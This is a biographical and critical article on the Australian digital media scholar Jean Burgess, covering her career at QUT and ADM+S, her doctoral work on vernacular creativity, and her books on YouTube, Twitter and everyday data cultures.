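# Jean Burgess: academic career, from a doctorate on vernacular creativity to research on automation and generative AI

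## Who is Jean Burgess, and what posts has she held?

Jean Burgess is an Australian scholar of digital media and a Distinguished Professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. She studies platforms and what ordinary people do with them. Platforms are online services, such as YouTube and Twitter, that host other people's content and set the terms on which it circulates. Her later work also covers generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, and the automated systems that run inside platforms. She directs the QUT GenAI Lab and is also Associate Director of ADM+S, short for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a national research centre that several universities run together with funding from the Australian Research Council (ARC). In 2026 the Australian Academy of the Humanities elected her its President.

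Burgess completed her doctorate at QUT in 2007 and has worked there ever since, apart from a few months as a visitor at Microsoft. She began as a postdoctoral researcher in another professor's program, became deputy director of a national centre, founded a research centre at QUT, and then took a senior post in a second national centre.

### From music to media research

Before she became a researcher, Burgess worked for ten years as a classical flautist and music educator, and did some composing and producing, according to *Vernacular Creativity*, a 2007 interview by the American media scholar Henry Jenkins. Jenkins had been an outside examiner of her doctoral thesis. Her QUT staff profile, *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess*, lists honours degrees in music and in arts and a Master of Philosophy, a research degree below the doctorate, all from the University of Queensland, also in Brisbane.

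Burgess's master's thesis, *High Culture as Subculture*, was about Brisbane's contemporary chamber music scene. Scholars had mostly used "subculture" for groups such as punks and mods, but Burgess applied it to people who played new music for small concert audiences. In 2004 she also coordinated a University of Queensland course on music subcultures and the media. Her move from flute to media studies was therefore less abrupt than her list of degrees suggests.

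Burgess had moved into cultural studies, a field that took shape in Britain in the 1950s and 1960s. It takes the culture of ordinary life, such as television, pop music and hobbies, as seriously as universities had taken literature and fine art. Its scholars study what people do with that culture, and how it supports or unsettles the power that some groups hold over others.

Early on, Burgess preferred to ask who gets a voice and who gets included. She told Jenkins that these questions "offer more hope for pragmatic interventions" than looking for resistance, as much of cultural studies had done by seeking signs that audiences were quietly refusing what the media industries sold them. She did not present this as a break, and pointed to an older tradition in the field concerned with education and self-representation. In keeping with this preference, she regularly ran community digital storytelling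 workshops during her doctorate, in which people with no media training made short autobiographical films from their own voice and photographs.

Her doctorate, in QUT's Creative Industries program, was on "vernacular creativity", her term for everyday creative practices such as storytelling and family photography that predate digital media and are changed by it. Jenkins considered the program a sibling of the Convergence Culture Consortium, the research group he worked with in the United States. Joshua Green, a postdoctoral researcher in the QUT program, had left to lead the consortium's research team. By the time of the interview, Burgess and Green were already working on a large study of YouTube, which became her first well-known book.

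Her first post after the thesis was a postdoctoral research fellowship at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Creative Industries and Innovation at QUT. She worked in "Uses of Multimedia", a program that the cultural studies scholar John Hartley ran on a Federation Fellowship, an ARC award for senior researchers. She was also reviews editor of the *International Journal of Cultural Studies* and became one of its co-editors in 2018.

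She then held her own ARC postdoctoral fellowship from 2010 to 2012. For the associated project, she worked with Axel Bruns, a QUT colleague, to map what Australians were posting on online social networks. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, lists her as a senior research fellow at QUT from 2010, an associate professor from 2012 and a professor from 2015.

Burgess also held administrative posts while doing research. According to *Jean Burgess*, a biography from the early years of ADM+S, she was deputy director of the Centre of Excellence she had joined as a postdoctoral fellow from 2011 to 2014, and also served as Director of Research Training for QUT's Creative Industries Faculty. She spent one period away from Brisbane, from February to June 2013, as a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research New England. Nancy Baym, with whom she later wrote a history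 of Twitter, worked there.

### The Digital Media Research Centre

In 2015, the year she was made a full professor, Burgess became the first director of QUT's new Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC), a post she held until 2020. According to the early ADM+S biography, she also led the centre's establishment. Her deputy directorship of a national centre that worked on the creative industries had ended in 2014, so she went more or less directly from that role to building a university centre for digital media. She still holds her chair in the DMRC, jointly with QUT's School of Communication.

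The doctoral theses she supervised in those years suggest the questions she was working on with younger researchers. They focused on particular events and sites, and on what people did there. In a thesis finished in 2018, one student traced the racist abuse of the Indigenous footballer Adam Goodes across Twitter, YouTube and Facebook, and argued that the platforms played a part in it, which the student called "platformed racism". Another student that year compared how people contested rumours on social media after the 2014 Sydney siege and the 2015 explosions in the Chinese port of Tianjin. Later theses dealt with BuzzFeed and its Australian counterparts (2019) and the political use of images of the dead (2020).

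Her grants show the same habit over a longer period. The ARC makes two main kinds of project grant. A Discovery grant pays for research that academics propose themselves, while a Linkage grant requires a partner outside the university that shares the work and the cost. QUT lists eight such projects for Burgess, besides the two Centres of Excellence:

| Start | Subject of the project | ARC scheme |
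|---|---|---|
| 2010 | What Australians post on online social networks | Discovery |
| 2011 | Digital storytelling, community arts and community media | Linkage |
| 2012 | Social media during natural disasters | Linkage |
| 2015 | Digital comedy as a way to teach young men about sexual health | Linkage |
| 2016 | How scholars' contributions affect public debate | Linkage |
| 2020 | Everyday promotional cultures on Instagram, with machine vision as the tool | Discovery |
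| 2024 | Australians' experiences of algorithmic culture on TikTok | Discovery |
| 2025 | Generative AI and the future of academic writing and publishing | Discovery |

All four Linkage projects began between 2011 and 2016, when Burgess did most of her grant-funded work with outside partners under her own name. Her past partners include the telecommunications company Telstra, Australia Post, the State Library of Queensland, the National Film and Sound Archive, Queensland's Department of Community Safety, a reproductive health service and several community broadcasters. After 2020, such partnerships could run through ADM+S, which has its own partners. The table is incomplete because QUT leaves out projects with other funders for confidentiality.

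In 2015 Burgess was an invited keynote speaker at the opening plenary of the International Communication Association's conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The association is the main international society for communication research. In 2018 QUT gave her a Vice-Chancellor's Award for Excellence. In 2019 she helped develop the curriculum of QUT's master's degree in digital communication, and she has supervised research projects in the degree since 2023.

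### ADM+S and the GenAI Lab

Burgess left the DMRC directorship in August 2020 for ADM+S, an ARC Centre of Excellence that began that year. Unlike a university research centre such as the DMRC, a Centre of Excellence is a group of universities that work on a common problem with one large ARC grant, usually for about seven years. Each university's share of the centre is called its "node". RMIT University in Melbourne hosts ADM+S, which studies automated decision-making, the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions that affect people. Examples include a welfare agency's eligibility software and the system that picks the next video on TikTok. A scholar of platforms has most to offer on the second kind of system.

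She has held three roles in the centre. She is Associate Director, which makes her part of its national leadership, and convenor of the QUT node, which makes her responsible for the Brisbane part. She was also co-leader of the Data program, one of the centre's research strands. QUT's current profile of her lists the first two roles but not the third, so she may well have passed it on. The third appears in the early ADM+S biography and in the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess FAHA*, which repeats much of the same text. The Academy's *Council*, a list of its office bearers from 2026, confirms that she was still Associate Director that year and adds the title of co-Chair.

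From 2020 to 2023 she also sat on the ARC's College of Experts, a body of academics that assesses applications for ARC grants. She was therefore advising the council on other grants while helping to lead a centre that depended on ARC funding. This is fairly common among senior researchers in Australia, where the ARC funds most of the basic research outside medicine.

QUT made her a Distinguished Professor, a title above that of full professor, in October 2023. ADM+S (2023) attributed the appointment to her research contributions and global reputation, and counted more than 120 scholarly publications that she had written or edited, including seven books. QUT's vice-chancellor, Margaret Sheil, singled out the rapid report on generative AI that Burgess had just co-led for the Australian Government. The report seems to have marked a turn toward that subject in her career. In 2024 she became director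 of the QUT GenAI Lab, which studies generative AI as a social and cultural matter, and she held that post in 2026 along with the one at ADM+S.

The change shows in her biographies. ACOLA's *Professor Jean Burgess* (2022), a short biography published by the Australian Council of Learned Academies in August 2022, describes her as working on "digital media technologies, platforms, and cultures". QUT's current biography has nearly the same sentence but lists AI technologies alongside digital media. The change is clearer in her students' work. Of the five current doctoral projects that QUT lists under her supervision, four concern generative AI or large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their topics are fact-checking, care ethics in people's relationships with the models, traditional Chinese culture in AI-generated images, and internet celebrity. The fifth project is on TikTok. None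 of the nine completed theses listed has generative AI in its title, though the latest, from 2025, is about bots on Reddit. Both lists are selections, and doctoral students have some choice of topic, but the shift towards generative AI is still clear.

### Learned academies and the presidency

Burgess is a Fellow of the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the Queensland Academy of Arts and Sciences and the International Communication Association. The International Communication Association fellowship is probably the newest, since it is missing from ACOLA's August 2022 biography but appears in the ADM+S notice of October 2023.

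The Australian Academy of the Humanities has mattered most to her career. Nickels (2021), in *Prof Jean Burgess elected to the Australian Academy of the Humanities*, reports that it elected her in November 2021 as one of 25 new Fellows, and calls the fellowship the highest honour for humanities scholars in Australia. The Academy's *Announcing 2021 Academy Fellows* (2021) describes her field as the "social and cultural transformations associated with digital media". She belongs to the Academy's section for culture and communication studies, and co-convened its 54th annual symposium, on automation.

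In November 2025, the Academy elected her to its Council, the group of Fellows that sets its strategy and policy and oversees its management (ADM+S, 2025). Her term as an ordinary member was to run until 2028, but late in 2026 QUT announced her election as President in *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess elected President of the Australian Academy*. The university took the election as a sign of its own leadership in the humanities, arts and social sciences.

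Burgess succeeds Stephen Garton, a historian whom the Academy elected as its 20th President in November 2023 for a term ending in 2026. She should therefore take over at about the end of 2026, and would be the 21st President. Recent presidents have served three years.

Burgess became President unusually quickly, after five years as a Fellow. Garton had been a Fellow for 23 years before taking the office, and Garton's predecessor, Lesley Head, for 16. Garton had also been a dean, provost and interim vice-chancellor at the University of Sydney, whereas Burgess has helped to run research centres. Graeme Turner, one of the founders of cultural studies in Australia and President from 2004 to 2007, came from the same area of the humanities as Burgess.

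## What did her doctoral thesis on vernacular creativity find?

In *Vernacular Creativity and New Media*, which she finished at QUT in 2007, Burgess asked whether new media let the population "at large" take a more meaningful part in public culture through the creative things people already did. She found this happening on Flickr, a photo-sharing website, and in digital storytelling workshops, but with limits. Flickr most benefited people who already had the right skills, and the workshops needed an institution to pay for them.

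At the time, some people argued that cheap cameras, blogs and video sites had democratised the media, and *Time* magazine made "You" its Person of the Year for 2006. Others saw mostly trivia, or unpaid work for the companies that owned the websites. The entrepreneur Andrew Keen argued against amateurs in his 2007 book, *The Cult of the Amateur*. Burgess called her own position "critical optimism". She treated wider participation as a real possibility, but asked who got to participate and on whose terms.

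Her supervisors were John Hartley and Jo Tacchi. Hartley had argued in *Uses of Television* (1999) that audiences learn a kind of citizenship from popular entertainment, and Burgess took up that idea. Tacchi, a media anthropologist, had helped develop a method in which researchers work inside a community media project and feed what they learn back into it. Burgess worked in a similar way in the storytelling workshops.

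Jenkins examined the finished thesis, but he had already influenced it through his studies of fans. Fans had shown scholars that audiences could make things as well as watch them. But Burgess told Jenkins that fans were "pretty extraordinary, intensively engaged media consumers", and she wanted to know about people with a looser attachment to popular culture. People who keep family albums are a better test of whether the media have opened up than people who write *Star Trek* novels.

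### What the term means

Burgess worked out her definition of vernacular creativity partly on Creativity Machine, the research blog she kept during the doctorate. The clearest short version is in *‘defining’ vernacular creativity*, a post from about May 2006. Her examples run "from scrapbooking to family photography" to the stories people tell in casual chat. She borrowed "vernacular" from the study of language, where it means colloquial speech. Because these practices belong to a place, as colloquial speech does, she thought a researcher had to look at where and how people carried them out. The practices also sit outside the value systems of art and of commercial production such as television. They are centuries older than any particular technology, though new technologies change their forms and social uses.

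The last part of the definition challenges both enthusiasts and critics of new media. If people were making albums and telling stories long before the web, then the web did not create their creativity, so enthusiasts were wrong to call it a revolution and critics could not treat it as a symptom of the web. Burgess used "remediation", a term from the media scholars Jay David Bolter and Richard Grusin, for the reworking of an older media practice in a newer medium, as when a family album becomes an online photostream. The audience might be new, since strangers can find a photostream and respond to it, whereas a family album is kept at home and shown to visitors.

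Readers of the blog asked why she needed a new term, and one suggested "folk art". Burgess replied that "folk" implies pure traditions, usually opposed to commercial culture, whereas the people she studied borrowed freely from television and pop. She added that nobody would call domestic digital photography, or telling tall tales in the pub, folk art. "DIY" would have taken her into "street-cool avant-garde punk territory". She also avoided "amateur" because of its connotations. The word defines people by their distance from professionals, but a parent taking snapshots at a birthday party isn't trying to be a press photographer. In another post on Creativity Machine, she noted that "amateur" also fails to distinguish hobbies such as stamp collecting from more self-consciously creative pursuits such as playing in a band.

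Burgess turned the existing phrase "vernacular creativity" into a research concept. In the same month, Creativity Machine (2006) quoted the British critic Tom Lubbock, who had already used the phrase in a review of an exhibition of contemporary popular art.

The best objection came from a reader who had just finished a doctorate on Australian zines, small magazines that people write and photocopy themselves. The reader agreed that zines were vernacular creativity but wanted to keep the term "DIY", because zine makers cared about it and it seemed unfair to take it from them. Burgess answered that she did not exclude "DIY" or "folk" and only wanted a term that had its own associations. That is reasonable up to a point, but a scholar's word, chosen for its neutrality, still replaces the words people use for themselves, which is awkward in a project about letting ordinary people speak.

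Burgess described the definition as heuristic, meant to orient readers and not to draw boundaries, so it is hard to say what falls outside it. For example, quite a few of Flickr's keenest members had expensive cameras and posted carefully composed pictures for other photographers to admire. They were already working by something like the standards of art.

### Flickr in Brisbane

Burgess spent more than two years as a participant observer on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that opened in 2004 and that Yahoo bought the following year. Members uploaded photographs to a personal photostream, labelled them, commented on each other's pictures and joined groups built around a subject or a place. She interviewed seven members of two Brisbane groups at length and made two field trips to meetups, where members met in person.

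The example she gave Jenkins comes from one of the groups, Brisbanites. An Italian member with the username Pizzodesevo, who had lived in several Australian cities in the 1950s and 1960s, began posting scans of slides from the 1950s. Some members admired the pictures in the comments, some gave technical advice about scanning, and some tried to work out where Pizzodesevo had stood and how much the place had changed in 46 years. Then one member in Brisbane, without being asked, started photographing the same locations and posting the results. Pizzodesevo combined some of the old and new pictures into side-by-side images. These prompted more discussion of what had happened to the city, much of it nostalgic, from people too young to remember the Brisbane in the slides.

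A box of ordinary slides led to a game, and then to a conversation about a city between people who had mostly not known each other. Burgess counted this as cultural citizenship, which she defined as taking part in public culture by representing oneself and encountering people who are different. She contrasted this idea with the view of the American political scientist Robert Putnam, who had argued that private, commercial leisure was weakening the bonds between neighbours. She thought that people pursuing their own hobby on Flickr had ended up with a shared interest in the place where they lived.

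The story is a limited example of citizenship, since nobody in it objects to a demolition or writes to the council. The difference they encounter is also mild, because the Italian once lived in Australia and shares an interest in photography with the Brisbane people he or she meets. Burgess told Jenkins that the potential was real, "albeit at a modest scale". Her argument depends on many such moments adding up, and one example cannot show that they do. But the online exchange did send somebody out into the streets, which is some evidence against the view that time on the internet simply replaces local life.

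The same example also shows what members needed to take full part in Flickr. One had to own a scanner and know how to get a decent image from an old slide, while another needed a digital camera, free time and the sense that rephotographing a street would be interesting. Burgess found that although the site was open to anyone with an internet connection, the people who used it most fully had particular skills and cultural capital, the sociologists' term for the tastes and knowledge that give a person standing in a group. A newcomer could upload fifty holiday snaps and get no response, and so have access to the site without any of the conversation that interested Burgess.

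### Digital storytelling

Digital storytelling workshops, by contrast, go to people who would never have joined Flickr and teach them to make short films. The method came from California in the 1990s. Participants usually begin in a story circle, where they try out their stories on each other. Each then writes a short script, records it, scans some personal photographs and edits the pictures to fit the voice. Each film runs for about two minutes, and the group watches them all together at the end.

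Burgess studied three programs. The BBC's Capture Wales, which started in 2001, took the workshop to communities around Wales and put the films on the BBC's website. QUT's Youth Internet Radio Network, set up in January 2004, worked with young people in cities, regional towns and Indigenous communities in Queensland. Sharing Stories collected the memories of people connected with Kelvin Grove Urban Village, a new housing and business district beside one of QUT's Brisbane campuses. Burgess trained in the method, then helped run workshops, and also observed them as a researcher. Tacchi was also a trainer at the first Youth Internet Radio Network workshop where Burgess taught.

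Minna Brennan, one of the storytellers, was 86 and very different from the young bloggers whom admirers of new media usually had in mind. A website alone would probably not have brought her into digital culture. The workshop gave her a reason to tell a story to people outside her own circle, and it produced a film that could be shown afterwards. But staff operated the editing software, so they helped decide how long a photograph stayed on screen and what came after it, choices that matter a good deal in a two-minute film.

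In digital storytelling the pictures follow the voice, so if Brennan chose what to tell and told it in her own voice, the most important part of the film was hers. Most television documentaries give the people who appear in them far less control. The workshops' claim to teach skills is harder to defend. Supporters of digital storytelling often promised participants both a voice and new skills, but a participant whose film someone else edited gained a voice without learning enough to make another film at home.

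Burgess drew on this work in "Hearing Ordinary Voices", a 2006 article in *Continuum*, an Australian journal of media and cultural studies. It appeared in a special issue she co-edited on whether cultural studies scholars should stop posing as heroes or experts. She argued that as more people gained the means to make media, scholars had to ask who was heard and what came of it, as well as who got to speak. By that standard, a finished film is only a partial success if nobody outside the workshop watches it.

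### Taking sentimental stories seriously

Many digital stories are sentimental. People talk about a grandmother, an illness they survived or the town where they grew up, often over soft music, and they tend to end on an uplifting note. A critic trained in cultural studies will read these stories for ideology, the assumptions that make the existing social order look natural, and find a cosy picture of the family or the nation in which personal courage overcomes every trouble.

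Burgess thought this reading missed how the stories worked. Untrained storytellers have familiar phrases and stock situations to hand, and these let strangers recognise the feeling at once. The same qualities that make the films look uncool or conservative to a critic therefore help them connect people. She also objected that when someone who has never had a public voice finally gets one, academics respond first by explaining that the voice is not really theirs.

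This seems right as an argument against reading the stories *only* as ideology, but it is a weaker reason to drop the ideological reading altogether, because a film can move everyone in the room and still leave out the landlord. The sponsors also had an interest in the stories. Kelvin Grove Urban Village was a joint venture between QUT and Queensland's housing department, built partly on the site of a former military barracks, so the university was collecting fond memories of a place it was helping to develop. This matters even if nobody censored anything. Workshop leaders steer people towards stories that are short and have a shape, and an ongoing grievance has no ending yet. Anna Poletti, who studies life writing, made a related argument in "Coaxing an Intimate Public", a 2011 article in *Continuum*, that the coaching in these workshops draws people towards some kinds of life story and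 away from others.

The evidence for Burgess's claim that sentiment connects people also has a gap. The claim is about audiences, but the audience she could watch most closely was the workshop participants, who had spent hours or days listening to each other before the films were shown. People who find the same films on a website don't have that reason to respond kindly.

### The two cases together

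The cases have nearly opposite faults. Flickr was free or cheap to join and could take any number of people, but they had to learn on their own, and those who already knew how to take and discuss photographs did best. The workshops reached people Flickr missed, but they needed trainers, equipment and several days for perhaps ten people at a time, so they could run only where an institution would pay.

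The workshops were also poorly connected to the web. Young people made 51 stories in the Youth Internet Radio Network's workshops, held at ten sites, but the website for streaming them was not due to open until early 2006, two years after the project began. On Flickr a picture could draw a comment within minutes, and the Brisbane slides became interesting only because people responded to them. A digital story was a finished work with no obvious place for a reply. Burgess thought the promise of the internet lay in turning self-expression into conversation, so for her this was a serious shortcoming.

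Neither Flickr's members nor the participants in Capture Wales owned what they depended on. Early in 2007 Yahoo made Flickr's longest-standing members switch to Yahoo accounts, and many of them complained loudly, to no effect. The BBC ended Capture Wales in 2008. Burgess's optimism is still reasonable, but it depends on decisions made by companies and public bodies. Open websites and funded workshops cannot replace each other, so a government that wanted wider participation would have to fund the teaching and also take an interest in how the websites were run.

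### Limits and later use

Seven interviews in one city cannot show how common anything was on Flickr. The choice of people matters even more than the number, because members of local groups, especially those who go to meetups, are the people the site worked for. Burgess could not learn much from them about people who posted a few pictures and stopped, or who used Flickr only to send baby photographs to relatives. The second group may have been closer to the ordinary users she was after. Her finding that skilled people got the most from the site is plausible, but a survey would have tested it better.

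She was also part of what she studied, as a member of Flickr and a facilitator in the workshops. This let her see things an outsider would have missed, such as how much work staff put into a participant's film. It also gave her reasons to want the workshops to succeed, and participants may have been reluctant to tell a friendly trainer that the day had bored them. Her next large project, on YouTube, partly addressed the problem by combining close study with large-scale content analysis.

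The concept spread quickly. MIT (2007) posted the opening of the Jenkins interview on one of its websites on 8 October, and the same month Fresh and New's *Jean Burgess on ‘Vernacular Creativity’* (2007) recommended the thesis to museum workers. The blog's writer liked that Burgess traced everyday creativity back to before the internet, a past that "too many of us have conveniently and uncritically forgotten". Museums could use the idea because many already held the kind of family albums and home-made objects she was writing about.

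Geographers had begun using the phrase "vernacular creativity" before Burgess finished her thesis. A follow-up post linked from Creativity Machine pointed to a call for papers for a geography conference in San Francisco that used it "in almost exactly the same way as I do". In 2009 the geographers Tim Edensor, Deborah Leslie, Steve Millington and Norma Rantisi published a collection called *Spaces of Vernacular Creativity*. They challenged the fashionable belief that a city's creativity comes from its designers and software developers, and used the term for what everyone else was making.

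## What do her main books argue, and with whom did she write them?

After the close-up work of her thesis, Burgess counted videos for her first book, which she wrote with Joshua Green. She has co-written every book since. The three books are all about how much say people have over services that companies own. In the first, users help create YouTube. In the second, they invent features that Twitter then takes over, and in the third they mostly find ways around systems they didn't design.

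### YouTube, with Joshua Green

In *YouTube*, Burgess and Green (2009) asked what YouTube was for, at a time when even the company seemed unsure. The site opened in June 2005 with the slogan "Your Digital Video Repository", which suggests a place to store home movies, and later changed it to "Broadcast Yourself". The founders once offered $100 to attractive girls who would post ten or more videos, and reportedly got no replies. Then a sketch from the American television show *Saturday Night Live* drew more than five million views, and newspapers began to take notice. NBC Universal demanded the sketch's removal in February 2006. Google bought the site that October for $1.65 billion.

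Burgess and Green argued that YouTube's value comes jointly from the company, the uploaders, and the audiences who watch and respond. The uploaders included television networks, advertisers, museums, activists and people with a webcam. Each group tended to treat the site as if it were built for them, with little thought for the others, and Burgess and Green traced many of YouTube's conflicts to this. For example, a record company may consider a concert clip theft even though the fan who posted it meant it as a tribute.

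To test ideas like this, Burgess and Green needed to know what was on YouTube, which held more than 85 million videos by April 2008. Computer scientists had mapped the site on a large scale, but they relied on links and on labels chosen by uploaders, who often mislabelled videos to attract viewers. The anthropologist Patricia Lange had spent two years with members of the YouTube community. She described in detail how they used the site socially but wrote less about companies that used it for promotion. Burgess and Green wanted an approach between large-scale mapping and the close study of one community.

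They took 4,320 videos from four lists that YouTube then published: Most Viewed, Most Favorited, Most Discussed and Most Responded, the last for videos that had drawn video replies. They sampled on six days over two weeks in each of three months between August and November 2007, averaging 240 videos a day. Coders recorded each video's genre, whether it looked user-made or came from a traditional media company, and what kind of person or organisation had uploaded it. They counted fans who recut television footage into something new as makers, but not people who posted the footage almost unchanged.

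About half the videos were user-made and about half came from traditional media. Individuals with no apparent link to any organisation had uploaded around two-thirds of the total. At least a sixth of the sample was therefore professional material that ordinary members had posted largely unchanged, in effect distributing television unpaid.

The results also varied with the measure of popularity. Video blogs, or vlogs, in which someone talks to the camera, made up nearly 40 per cent of the Most Discussed videos and just over a quarter of the Most Responded. Clips from traditional media could attract many viewers but did not seem to prompt much discussion.

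Oprah Winfrey opened a YouTube channel in November 2007. Her staff stopped people from embedding the videos on other sites and vetted the comments. YouTube members posted protest videos, many of them because they worried that celebrities would crowd them out. A year later the channel had 47,909 subscribers, just over a tenth as many as Michael Buckley, who talked about celebrity gossip on camera and regularly exchanged messages with his viewers. Buckley was also making money from YouTube, but for Burgess and Green the important difference was that he took part in the site's culture, while Winfrey's team treated the site as one more outlet for a television show.

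The first reviews were friendly. Harmer (2010), in *YouTube*, commended Burgess and Green for recognizing that the site deserved a book. Kavoori (2011) called the survey an important first step but objected that it did not address content, and so could not show whose stories people were telling on YouTube. That criticism is a little harsh, since the study sorted thousands of videos by genre, but a count of vlogs does not show who the vloggers were or what they talked about.

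A more serious problem is that the sample came entirely from lists of popular videos. A video of a child's birthday with thirty views could not have made those lists, yet it is much closer to the everyday creativity of Burgess's thesis than anything on the Most Viewed page. The half-and-half split describes what was popular on YouTube in late 2007, not YouTube as a whole.

Burgess and Green could not repeat the count for the second edition in 2018 because YouTube had changed how it measured engagement and introduced recommendation algorithms, as Jonckheere (2019) explains in *Jean Burgess and Joshua Green, YouTube*. When each viewer gets a different selection, researchers can learn much less from a shared list of favourites. Burgess and Green kept the 2007 results as a historical record and wrote new commentary around them, so the book lacks a before-and-after comparison, which would have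 been its most valuable addition.

The second edition keeps the argument about co-creation but says more about money. Burgess and Green added material on influencers, on the companies that manage groups of channels, and on the "adpocalypse" of 2017, when advertisers objected to appearing beside controversial videos and YouTube removed advertising from many people's work. One example is an educational channel about the First World War that had videos flagged for violence. In a review, Furman (2020) highlights their warning that advertiser-friendly rules stifle progressive voices along with extremists. Burgess and Green treat YouTube as a patron that sets the terms on which its community can be creative.

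Jonckheere thought the update changed too little. The last chapter still opens with an Australian teenager's notorious party from 2008, an example that a reviewer had already called dated in 2010, while PewDiePie, by then one of the biggest stars on the site, is discussed only briefly. The complaint is fair, and the new material also somewhat weakens the thesis. "Co-created" was a useful word in 2009, when many people assumed that either the company or the amateurs were in charge. But it doesn't describe how power is divided, and by 2018 the company could cut off another co-creator's income by changing a rule.

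### The edited volumes

Between the two editions, Burgess co-edited four collections. *Studying Mobile Media* (2012), with Larissa Hjorth and Ingrid Richardson, is about the iPhone and how it changed mobile communication. *A Companion to New Media Dynamics* (2013), with John Hartley and Axel Bruns, surveys how digital media change and how scholars should study that change. *Twitter and Society* (2014), with Bruns, Katrin Weller, Merja Mahrt and Cornelius Puschmann, covers research methods for Twitter and how people used it in politics, journalism and emergencies. *The SAGE Handbook of Social Media* (2018), with Alice Marwick and Thomas Poell, is a general reference work on the field.

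### Twitter, with Nancy Baym

In *Twitter*, a short book from 2020, Burgess and Baym asked how a service for telling friends what you were doing became central to politics and news. Their method, which they call platform biography, tells a platform's history through the changing uses and meanings of its features. In a later webinar, *Platform Biography*, they explained that they were trying to avoid people's tendency to treat a platform as one fixed technology that causes changes in society. The company, the technology and the cultures around it keep reshaping each other, so a claim about what "Twitter" does to politics may be true of 2009 but not of 2016.

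Burgess and Baym followed three Twitter features: the @ sign for addressing someone, the hashtag and the retweet. Features are convenient to follow because users, engineers and advertisers all have to deal with them. Burgess and Baym used company announcements, press coverage and old versions of the site, and they interviewed people about their own years on Twitter. Carrigan (2020), in *The Co-Production of Platforms by Users*, calls the interview technique "platform-elicitation" and values it for recovering users' arguments about how to behave. Archived web pages would show when a button appeared, but not what people had argued about beforehand.

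The retweet shows how this works. In its first years, Twitter had no button for passing on someone else's message, so people copied the text into a new message and typed "RT" and the writer's name in front. Messages were limited to 140 characters, and users often had to cut text to fit the credit in. They disagreed about how much they could cut, where to put the name and whether they could add a comment. At this stage, users wrote each retweet themselves, and it could be a compliment, a correction or a joke.

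Twitter introduced its own retweet button in November 2009. One click reproduced the original message intact under its writer's name and picture. This settled the argument about credit and made misquotation harder, but it removed the space for a comment and put strangers' pictures into people's timelines. Many users disliked it and kept typing "RT". Twitter didn't restore an easy way to add a comment until 2015, with what became known as the quote tweet.

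The button also made retweets easy to count. Software might miss a typed "RT", but it could reliably record each click, and the total became a public score for the message and its writer. Part of people's conversations became a measure of reach, which suited journalists, politicians and advertisers. The hashtag had a similar history. Chris Messina, a user, proposed it in 2007 as a way to group messages, and Twitter turned hashtags into links two years later. Carrigan calls the results of building such habits into the software ambiguous, which seems right, since millions of people who would never have learned the typed conventions could use the button.

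The account's main weakness is its choice of features. All three began with users, so a history built on them was likely to find that users had made Twitter. Had Burgess and Baym followed the ranked timeline, which the company introduced in 2016 despite loud protests, or its advertising system, users would have seemed much less influential. The method doesn't require this choice. One of Burgess's doctoral students has since used it to study DTube, a decentralised video service, in a thesis that QUT lists under 2024.

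The biography covers most of Twitter's history under that name, but not the end of it. Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. Retweets became "reposts", and the blue tick, which had marked accounts whose identity Twitter had checked, became available to paying subscribers. In June 2025 Musk banned hashtags from advertisements on X because he found them ugly.

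The sale supports the book's warning against treating a platform as a fixed object. It fits less well with the idea that company and users shape each other, because one owner changed the name, the staff and the rules within months, and the users' main option was to leave. Burgess has since returned to the earlier period in a 2025 article with two colleagues, listed by QUT, which presents a "minor history" of the bots that Twitter's users built and their afterlives. Many of these bots had depended on free access to Twitter's systems, and the company withdrew most of that access in 2023.

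### Everyday Data Cultures, with Kath Albury, Anthony McCosker and Rowan Wilken

Burgess wrote her third co-authored book with Albury, McCosker and Wilken, all colleagues from ADM+S. Albury and McCosker are professors of media and communication at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, and Wilken works at RMIT. QUT still lists the book as her latest, and the newer publications on her profile are articles and chapters.

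*Everyday Data Cultures* (Burgess, Albury and colleagues, 2022) starts from "datafication", the conversion of daily activities into digital data that companies and governments can act on. The book examines how people use, understand and contest data and automated systems in their daily lives, whereas most scholarship on datafication examines what organisations do to people with data. Its three main chapters cover intimate life, the skills people pick up, and what they do together in public.

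One of the opening examples takes place outside a courthouse in Oakland, California, where an activist at a demonstration against police violence starts filming an officer who has confronted him. The officer plays a Taylor Swift song on his own phone, expecting YouTube's copyright software to detect the music and take the video down before many people see it. But the video spreads on Reddit and Twitter, where viewers swap advice on editing the sound so that the software won't detect it.

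Neither the officer nor the viewers worked for YouTube, but they all had a decent idea of how its software behaved and tried to use it for their own ends. A study of YouTube's code or business model would miss this. The example also keeps the argument from being too optimistic, since the police officer is the most inventive user in it.

Albury gave a stronger example of collective action in *Everyday Data Cultures* (2022), an ADM+S podcast with three of the four co-authors. Doulas, breastfeeding advocates, pole dancers and sex workers suspected that Instagram was quietly hiding their posts, which the company denied. They had no access to Instagram's system, so they tested it by posting different kinds of pictures and checking which ones other people could see. Then, on an agreed day, they flooded the executives' tagged photos with images of unclothed bodies. Company staff later admitted that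 some suppression had taken place.

The book mainly argues against "Big Critique", which is Burgess and her co-authors' term for urgent, polemical writing about the unprecedented power of the large technology companies. Their examples include Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's *The Costs of Connection*, but the clearest is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff argued that companies turn the traces people leave online into predictions and use these to manipulate behaviour. Burgess and her colleagues grant that Zuboff drew attention to urgent problems. But they object that a company selling advertisements also wants people to believe it can steer behaviour, so a critic who takes this for granted repeats the company's sales pitch. Some analysts think targeted advertising works much less well than its sellers claim, in which case the critics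 have helped exaggerate its power.

They connect this habit to the "technological sublime", the historian David Nye's term for the near-religious awe that Americans have felt before great works of engineering. On this view, prophecies that AI will save or ruin everyone belong to the same tradition, and both leave ordinary people with nothing to do. Burgess (2022) made the case again on her own in *Everyday data cultures*, a two-page piece for the journal *AI & Society* that appeared in print in 2023. Writing about AI and automation in urban life, she asked researchers to look for "resources of hope" in the practical solutions that people and communities come up with.

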